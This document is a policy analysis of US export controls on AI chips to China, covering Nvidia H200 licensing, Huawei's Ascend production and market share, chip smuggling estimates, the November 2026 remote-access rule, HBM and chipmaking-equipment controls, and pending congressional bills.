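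The refusal softened in the summer. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more companies had licenses. A month later, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *英伟达H200芯片小批量入华 字节腾讯各获万片* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds that the American licenses allowed up to 100,000 chips per company and that some of the chips had to go to Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was issuing import licenses case by case and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

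These "small" shipments grew, and between August and October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On November 17, Kress, who was then also interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

| Period | Chips | Nvidia's licensed sales to China |
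|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | H20 | None |
| August–October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million |
| May–July 2026 | H200 | Less than $1 billion |
| August–October 2026 | Hopper generation | $2.4 billion |
| November 2026–January 2027 | Hopper generation | None expected |

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian account of an article in The Register, puts the H200 at under 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for May to July 2026. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion.

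Kress didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News presents it as Nvidia's own decision, made while Washington was tightening its rules, but also reports that Beijing had been refusing most deliveries. Nvidia's forecast of no Chinese data center sales through January doesn't show that the halt will last, because the company had made the same assumption in August, just before a quarter with $2.4 billion in such sales. Jensen Huang, who resigned in November and returned as chief executive later that month, was again defending licensed sales on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

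Even this brief opening mattered next to Huawei's output. If the $2.4 billion all went on chips, at no more than the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the newer B300, it paid for at least

$2.4 billion ÷ $40,000 = 60,000 chips.

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this is 60,000 H100e. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output averages about 220,000 H100e per quarter. Nvidia therefore added at least a quarter as much computing power as Huawei, with a chip from 2024 that Beijing was rationing.

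### Why Beijing turned the chips away

McGuire considered China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". McGuire argued that China is so short of computing power that any Nvidia chip would help, so its government must have been holding out for something better or, far less likely, have overestimated how many chips Chinese factories could make. Brookings instead sees the refusal as a long-term decision to build a domestic industry.

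When McGuire wrote in December 2025, recent events supported the bargaining theory. Beijing had refused the H20, and five months after Washington offered it again, Trump approved a chip more than six times as powerful. But Beijing then kept that chip out too. It could have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi Jinping in May. China also asked for easier access to HBM in the 2025 trade talks, which fits a plan to replace Nvidia better than a plan to buy from it.

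Brookings compares the refusal with China's treatment of foreign payment cards. In the early 2000s the government kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments, although their networks were better than the local one, UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 and agreed to open the market. But Visa is still waiting to enter, and Mastercard got its license only in 2020 and processed its first domestic payment in 2024. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals.

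The comparison helps explain the motive but is less helpful on the consequences, because a shopper with a less convenient card can still pay, while a lab with too few chips can't train the model it wants. If each of the ten companies had permission to buy 100,000 H200s, Beijing was turning down a million H100e, more than the roughly 890,000 that Huawei will probably produce in all of 2026.

The refusal also may not protect Huawei's sales. Huawei already sells nearly everything it can make, so a shipment of H200s wouldn't leave Ascends unsold. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, has a better explanation. He says easy access to Nvidia chips would weaken the incentive for cloud companies and developers "to optimize software stacks around local hardware".

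Nvidia's unreliability as a supplier gives Beijing another reason. Washington allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again within about two years. A Chinese company that built its systems around the H200 could expect the same. The November 2026 halt, whatever its cause, will have strengthened that view.

Brookings also argues that China's AI companies don't need American chips. This is the weakest part of its case, since ByteDance and Tencent took H200s once their government let them. Its account also gives no reason to expect that the government would let any in. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, which supports Brookings. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the H200 licenses as part of an agreement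 negotiated by the two governments, which partly supports McGuire. Beijing probably wants to replace Nvidia and is willing to let in a limited number of its chips until it can. Case-by-case permits let officials help the companies that need the chips most without giving the rest a reason to stop working on Ascends.

### Huawei's revenue and share of the market

Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, 60 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. That is still small next to Nvidia's data center revenue, which was $107.6 billion between August and October 2026, or about $12 billion every ten days.

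In September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. According to ServerNews, Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect and based the claim on its own data. The claim is still believable for direct sales, because Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to less than $3.4 billion in the two quarters from May to October, and it had sold no H200s there earlier in the year. Huawei averaged about $3 billion a quarter, so its lead was much narrower in the second of those quarters, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion.

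Outside estimates agree on the direction, though they measure different things:

- Huang says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to an Associated Press story, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).
- The research firm Bernstein saw Huawei's share rising sharply by January 2026, and Li, in *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, described the two companies as level.
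- Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* gives a projection of 60 percent for Huawei by the end of 2026.
- Brookings put the American share at "exactly zero" in June 2026, which was about right for new sales at the time but not for the following months.

The 60 percent projection is at least consistent with Huawei's revenue. If $12 billion were 60 percent of the market, the whole market would be worth

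$12 billion ÷ 0.60 = $20 billion,

leaving $8 billion for Nvidia and all the other Chinese chipmakers. But market shares based on sales omit the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers. They can also miss chips that a company makes for its own data centers. Huawei's share of the chips sold in China is therefore higher than its share of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

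Xu said the Ascend's advantage over more powerful imported chips is guaranteed supply, but acknowledged that Huawei can't yet meet demand even in China and so won't be much of a threat to Nvidia outside China for some time.

Prices point to the same shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If customers keep buying, the chip must be worth at least the new price to them. But the increase also weakens one of the Ascend's selling points. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, a 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300. If that was the price before the increase, the new one is $32,000, and a dollar buys

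4,000 GB/s ÷ 32,000 = 0.125 GB/s,

compared with 0.2 GB/s from Nvidia. Chinese buyers who can't get a B300 may have to pay it anyway.

### What Chinese labs say and buy

According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, including in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. A lab that wants more chips has a motive to complain, but DeepSeek has also acted as though the shortage is real. Besides limiting access to V4, it is building a data center in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 950DTs.

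The order is one of the strongest signs of demand for the Ascend so far. It would take half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but its total computing power is about 81,000 H100e. McGuire put the largest data center operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at 275,000 H200s, which is more than three times as much computing power.

DeepSeek wants to run its models on these Huawei chips. Like other leading Chinese labs, it still trains largely on Nvidia, according to The Straits Times, and Tom's Hardware reports that many buyers still push for Nvidia chips. How labs use each kind of chip is more informative than sales totals, because a lab that owns both can choose which to use for each task.

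Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia isn't allowed to sell to China, but it doesn't say what the signs are. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, suggests the training may have happened in data centers abroad. If the report is right, Chinese labs are choosing Nvidia despite the extra cost, distance and legal risk.

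Some Chinese buyers that give up Nvidia choose suppliers other than Huawei. Brookings points out that Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models, so those three companies would rather not depend on it for chips. Alibaba has its own chip company, T-Head, and Baidu has a line of chips called Kunlun. Buyers can also turn to Cambricon, which doesn't run a rival cloud. TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up* reports that China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company, has put domestic AI chips into a data center in Qinghai province.

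Smaller suppliers are growing too. Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have all shipped sizable volumes, according to Tom's Hardware. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, up 147 percent on a year earlier, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, 2026). That is only about 4 percent of what Huawei would earn from AI chips in an average half-year of 2026.

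Buyers can choose more freely among these Chinese chips than between Chinese and American ones, so Huawei's lead over its domestic rivals is better evidence of what buyers prefer than its lead over Nvidia. But when every supplier is short of chips, buyers may take whatever they can get.

### What military-linked institutions ask for

Brookings mentions reports that institutions linked to China's military are still trying to obtain Nvidia chips. Some analysts conclude that the armed forces have no realistic alternative. Triolo disagrees and argues that Chinese chips are now good enough for military and commercial use.

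The reports deserve some weight because Beijing should find it easier to impose domestic chips on these institutions than on private companies. If even they ask for Nvidia, switching must be hard for at least some of their work. But a tender doesn't prove that an institution received the chips it wanted. A laboratory may also want a few Nvidia chips only because its existing programs use CUDA, which wouldn't mean that the military depends on Nvidia for large systems. Distinguishing these cases would require the number of chips, their purpose and proof of delivery.

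### Huawei's customers abroad

Foreign orders should be a better test of the Ascend, because most buyers outside China can also choose Nvidia. So far there have been too few to learn much from. Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times, and is leading a campaign backed by Beijing to export Chinese AI technology. Huawei's supervisory board chair, Guo Ping, told new employees in September that Ascends should be able to run every AI model, in China and beyond. Xu confirmed that Huawei supplies a limited number of customers abroad but said it had no plans to expand there for now, because Chinese customers come first.

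The lack of exports is therefore weak evidence that the chips are bad, because a company that can't fill its orders at home would sell little abroad even if its product were excellent. But it does show that Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia in other countries, even where American rules create an opening. Nvidia could lose customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia because of Washington's November rule on foreign data centers, Technopolis News reports, but Huawei has few chips to offer them.

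An American deal with the United Arab Emirates gives a sense of the quantities involved. McGuire cites a plan to sell the country 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and puts their processing power at half that of all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025. By total processing performance, using the B300's score of 54,000, they equal

35,000 × 54,000 ÷ 12,800 ≈ 148,000 Ascend 910Cs.

To match this sale, Huawei would have to export about a third of the 430,000 910C chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

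### Spending by American and Chinese cloud companies

In late 2025, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, according to McGuire. Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027 and spending by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to stay roughly flat. Both figures predate the H200 sales and Huawei's latest roadmap.

McGuire attributes the gap to Chinese companies being unable to buy enough chips to fill large data centers. The price increase for the 950DT supports this, since it shows customers want more chips than Huawei can deliver. But a shortage may not be the only reason. Chinese labs charge much less for their models, by some estimates a sixth of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge per token, so a data center may earn them less. Renting Nvidia chips abroad also usually counts as an operating cost rather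 than capital spending, so Chinese investment figures understate how much computing power the companies are paying for.

The ratio can also understate the American advantage, because a dollar buys more computing power from Nvidia than from Huawei. On Epoch AI's price assumptions before any increase, the difference is 3.4 times in FP4. If American companies spent seven times as much on chips and bought only B300s, while Chinese companies bought only 950DTs, the Americans would get

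7 × 3.4 ≈ 24 times

as much computing power. Real purchases are more mixed, and much of the money goes on buildings, power and networks. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, where the two chips cost about the same per unit, the gap would be closer to the sevenfold difference in spending.

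## How well each layer of the export controls has held

American export controls limit Chinese companies' supply of AI chips at four layers: finished chips, foundry services, HBM and chipmaking equipment. All four have leaked, but by very different amounts, and some will keep holding Huawei back for much longer than others.

### Which chips Nvidia may sell to China

An exporter needs a license from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China any AI chip above the agency's performance thresholds. In January 2026, BIS made licenses easier to get for the weaker of these chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth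 of about 4,800 GB/s, while its B300 is over both, at 54,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The license conditions include a cap on volume, checks on customers and testing in an American laboratory.

Fixed limits like these go out of date as Huawei improves. The Ascend 960DT, planned for early 2027, should have 9,600 GB/s of bandwidth, well over the limit. The 960PR should reach a TPP of 32,000 in FP4 later that year. If Huawei keeps to its roadmap, blocking H200 sales to China will soon do little to limit the quality of the chips China can get, but it will still greatly limit the quantity. The ban on Nvidia's newest chips will matter for much longer, because Rubin has a TPP of 140,000 and Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

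### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Smuggling usually starts with an ordinary sale. A company in Southeast Asia orders servers from an American manufacturer, supposedly for its own data center. It then passes them to brokers who ship them to China, where reselling them is legal. CSIS describes a case in which three men allegedly formed a company called Luxuriate Your Life, bought $390 million worth of servers from Dell and Supermicro, and moved them to Malaysia. Singapore charged them with obtaining the servers under false pretenses.

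Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public by the end of 2025:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| All others | About 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | About 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the computing power, and both figures are uncertain. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

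To estimate the total, Epoch has to guess how much smuggling stays hidden. It discounts the known cases for errors in reporting, to about 80 percent on average, and assumes that the authorities and the press detect somewhere between 10 and 80 percent of the trade. Applied to the whole table, those rates give

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 282,000 H100e

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch also discounts the big cases individually, which lowers its median for this method to 530,000. A second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

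Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk based its own estimate on that figure, and Epoch used part of the method.

Even with this uncertainty, smuggling has been large compared with Huawei's production. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e, while McGuire's figures for Huawei's whole output that year range from 320,000 to 650,000. The smuggled total through 2025 is also three times the computing power of all the H20s that China imported legally before Washington restricted them in April 2025. The restriction probably increased smuggling, since the Financial Times found that smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of AI chips in the next three months.

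On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules. His testimony confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't help estimate its scale.

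The government's response to Megaspeed shows how long enforcement can take. According to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Prosecutors did not unseal an indictment until December 8, 2026. It alleges that a Chinese electronics executive working for Megaspeed conspired with others to divert servers to China, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). By then, the chip that had been Nvidia's newest in 2024 was two generations old.

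### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab can also use banned chips without moving them to China. Since November 2023, American rules have required a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS confirmed this on May 31, 2026, after the retreat from another rule had left it unclear, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But these rules depended on who received the chips, so it was generally legal for a Chinese lab to rent time over the internet on chips that a Malaysian company owned.

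The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a supplier to get a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

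A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total:

| Chip | TPP | Number of chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B300 | 54,000 | About 220 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | About 86 |

A Chinese company could therefore still rent three 72-chip racks of B300s, or one of Rubins. This is too little to train a leading model today, but it isn't trivial. DeepSeek's final training run for the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. On 760 chips, that would take

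2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months.

The threshold will probably limit training more than inference. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. A large training run needs all its chips to communicate closely, so splitting it among unlinked sites is impractical. Inference is easier to divide. DeepSeek has served its models using decode groups of 144 H800s each, less than a fifth of the threshold, and nothing technical prevents a company from renting many such groups from unrelated providers.

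The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, like those of online shops and social media companies. The same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next, so the exemption depends on data center operators knowing what their customers run. BIS will also review license applications case by case, without presuming that it will refuse them. A later administration, or this one during a trade negotiation, could grant many licenses without changing the rule.

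A second part of the rule targets smuggling routes by requiring a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. The exemption applies only if exporters report the sales, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says they must do every month. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. These measures should make a repeat of Megaspeed harder, but smugglers can route chips through a sixth country, and the Supermicro case allegedly began with employees of an American company.

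Finally, the rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have sorted all countries into tiers for AI chip licenses and controlled the weights (learned parameters) of some AI models. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it. After the repeal, the direct product rule still applies to AI chips worldwide, so Nvidia chips made in Taiwan fall under American law wherever they go.

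### Foundry services and the status of Ascend chips

The foundry controls forbid TSMC and its competitors to make advanced AI chips for Huawei or other Chinese designers without a license. Their one known large failure was Huawei's purchase of about 2.9 million Ascend dies through Sophgo. Each die has half the processing power of a 910C, or about 0.4 H100e. If packaging ruined a fifth of them, they would still be worth

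2.9 million × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 930,000 H100e,

which is more than Epoch's median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China through 2025. One deceived supplier did more damage than the whole smuggling trade that Epoch estimates.

The leak was also easier to stop because only a few companies can make such chips. CSIS reports that TSMC halted production for the shell companies as soon as it discovered the fraud. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Before that rule, a foundry could more or less accept a customer's account of what a chip was for. Now it must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the foundry can show otherwise in one of several specified ways.

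The November 2026 rule removed some of those ways for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips. A front company in Singapore, for example, will find it harder to place an order like Sophgo's. The rule may not stop every order, since SemiAnalysis believes that TSMC still makes other Huawei chips, including a data center CPU, for new shell companies. A CPU or a network switch gives a foundry less reason for suspicion than an AI accelerator, which has a large, recognizable design.

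BIS has also tried to restrict the use of Huawei's finished chips. On May 13, 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it announced guidance that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Within days it reworded the announcement to leave out that phrase and warn companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

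BIS's legal argument was about how Huawei got the chips. American law forbids people to buy, use or service an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in producing or supplying it. BIS presumed that this was true of the 910B, the 910C and a planned 910D, because Huawei needed either a foreign foundry or American technology at a Chinese one. The TSMC dies found in the 910C support that argument for that chip. For the 950, BIS would have to rely on the American equipment at SMIC. Washington can't stop a Chinese data center from using Ascends, so the guidance matters mainly to companies in other countries, and Huawei has few chips to sell them.

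The foundry controls will stop mattering if SMIC can supply Huawei with enough working dies. SMIC may already be close to doing so, as long as HBM is scarcer than dies, but access to TSMC would still give Huawei much denser transistors and better yields.

### High-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) introduced a license requirement for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American law applies to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, as it does to TSMC, because they use American technology.

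This layer leaked most before it took effect. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. At eight stacks per chip and the usual packaging losses, that is enough for

7 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 700,000

Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei sold in 2025. A month's notice was therefore worth about a year of Huawei's best chip.

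The November 2026 rule gave exporters far less time. BIS published it without the usual advance notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and it took effect three days after BIS made it public. Stockpiling is less of a problem with rented computing in any case, because a lab can't store rented hours for later, though it can rush a training run through before the February deadline.

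Smugglers have since brought in smaller amounts of HBM, but Beijing asked for looser HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks, which suggests that the restriction still limits China. The 950PR lets Huawei avoid the restriction for some work. Huawei's training chips still need HBM, so the controls on it will matter until CXMT can make enough.

How soon that happens depends partly on the equipment controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that CXMT would have found it easier to make advanced HBM with better foreign tools. If so, weaker equipment controls would make the HBM controls lose their effect sooner, even if BIS enforced the HBM controls perfectly.

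### Why a ban on EUV machines lasts longer

AI Frontiers also credits the equipment controls with keeping China a "marginal producer" of AI chips. It compares the 200,000 chips that American officials expected Huawei to make in 2025 with the roughly one million reduced-performance chips that Nvidia reportedly sold legally to China in 2024. The 200,000 figure is probably much too low, but the conclusion is more credible because Huawei relied heavily on TSMC dies and foreign HBM in 2025.

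An equipment ban lasts longer partly because such large machines are hard to smuggle. ASML sold 48 EUV machines and 279 DUV machines in 2025, while Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. A government can realistically keep track of 48 machines, and a smuggled one would be of little use without ASML's engineers.

How well a control holds also depends on what a buyer has to do to replace the banned product. Huawei can do without the H100 without copying it, by using a different design, larger dies or more chips. To replace an EUV machine, China needs a powerful light source, nearly perfect mirrors, precise moving stages and the experience to run them together for months. China's prototype had not produced any chips by August 2026.

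An EUV machine kept out of China would also have made many generations of chips over its working life, whereas a B300 kept out is one chip that will be outdated in a few years. But this durability also helps China, because every DUV machine that arrived before a restriction keeps producing. SMIC has used such machines to print the 5 to 7 nm-class chips that the EUV ban was supposed to prevent, although the ban has made those chips expensive and limited their yield.

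### Older machines, servicing and the allies

Most of the remaining gaps in the controls involve DUV machines. The Dutch government restricts exports of ASML's most advanced equipment, but ASML still sells older DUV machines to China and services the ones already there. China aims to make only five DUV machines a year, so SMIC depends on ASML for most of its expansion.

Servicing matters because a sales ban doesn't affect machines that are already installed. A service ban would affect all of them as parts wear out and the manufacturer no longer replaces them. It would probably take effect slowly, because Chinese engineers have maintained these machines alongside ASML's engineers for years and local companies could make some of the parts.

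Another gap is that factories with ties to Huawei can order tools that Huawei can't, because the orders aren't in Huawei's name. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, five years after it went on the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by a listed company. Less than two months later, it suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The rule wouldn't have covered every such factory, because a company can control a factory with less than half the shares or none.

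The United States can't close these gaps without the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS credits "a major diplomatic effort" with getting allies to adopt similar controls after 2022, but the countries' control lists still differ. Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell China some etching tools for chip stacking that the American company Lam Research can't. When it does, Lam loses a sale and the Chinese factory still gets its tool.

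A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the allies to adopt Washington's rules. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The research firm Morningstar estimates the amount at 5 to 7 billion euros, or 15 to 21 percent of ASML's 2025 sales. It also thinks ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere, so the bill may do more political than financial damage.

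The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable in November (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten later described it as "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, given existing agreements. The Dutch trade minister left for Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. The objection is partly about sovereignty, and it also has some practical force, because Washington needs Dutch inspectors and licenses to enforce the EUV ban, and that ban matters more than the sales the bill would stop. But ASML will sell DUV machines to China only until Chinese companies can build their own, so restricting those sales will do less the longer Washington waits.

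### How stable the policy is

Washington has changed direction repeatedly since the start of 2025:

| Date | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule and foundry checks | Tighter |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | BIS agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tighter |
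| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Tighter |

The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The controls do cover more countries and activities than before, but the trend is less clear for the chips themselves, since in 2026 Nvidia could get a license to sell China the H200, which it could not have sold there in 2024.

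The reversals have mostly concerned finished chips and the companies on the Entity List. None let EUV machines into China, and none loosened the December 2024 controls on HBM, although China asked for that. The controls have so far been steadiest on the layers that would take China longest to replace. Controls on finished chips are more tempting to trade away because sales bring in money at once and the government can stop them later.

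Politics has also affected enforcement. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On November 16, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote access rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. BIS still has to grant the licenses and investigate violations, so how well the rule works will depend largely on BIS, even though it had little say in the rule.

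Congress is trying to make the policy harder to reverse. Besides the MATCH Act, it is considering two bills on finished chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China, a power that might have stopped the H200 decision. Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate's annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The other bill, on remote access, has passed the House, but the November rule already does much of what it proposes.

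The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would give the Commerce Department a year after passage to require that exported chips have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that lets the department choose among several methods, such as location checks by software or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company could move chips before a scheduled audit. The objection is reasonable, but it would be harder to hide from an auditor that 50,000 chips were missing, and an inventory check was enough to expose the gap at Megaspeed.

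By December 8, all three chip bills were in the House's version of the defense bill, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The same day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the equipment restrictions might slip to 2027. If they do, Congress will have tightened the controls on finished chips first. But a delay on DUV machines is harder to make up for than a delay on chips, because the machines China buys in the meantime will keep making chips for years.

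## Whether Huawei's progress argues for keeping, tightening or loosening the controls

While Congress debates new restrictions, analysts who largely agree on the facts about Huawei draw different conclusions. Some think the controls have held Huawei back and want to keep or tighten them. Others think the controls helped build Huawei into a rival. Still others think controls can only delay China, so their value depends on how the United States uses the extra time.

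### Huawei's lag as evidence that the controls work

The case for keeping the controls is that computing power is the only clear American advantage in AI. McGuire considers China equal or superior in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Computing power also matters more each year, because the amount that goes into a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, which McGuire attributes to the controls denying it advanced chipmaking equipment, TSMC's factories and foreign HBM. Selling American chips to China would therefore give China the one thing it can't make for itself in quantity. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made a similar case in 2026.

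Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 percent for 2026 supports the premise about Huawei's output. The premise about its cause needs more evidence than Huawei's lag behind Nvidia, because American rivals such as AMD also lag, even though they are free to use TSMC. McGuire himself told ChinaTalk that no other company can do what Nvidia does.

Huawei's own history is more persuasive. According to McGuire, the Ascend 910, which Huawei designed in 2019 and TSMC made, was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, ahead of Nvidia's V100. In 2026, Huawei is working with Chinese factories and selling a chip with half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 2022 model. Its shortages of HBM and good large dies also match the restrictions.

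In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, the historian Chris Miller (2025) proposed judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models and its share of AI infrastructure abroad. The controls have been effective at limiting China's chipmaking. They have also been effective at limiting its infrastructure abroad, since in late 2025 McGuire knew of no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. They have been much less effective at limiting the quality of its models.

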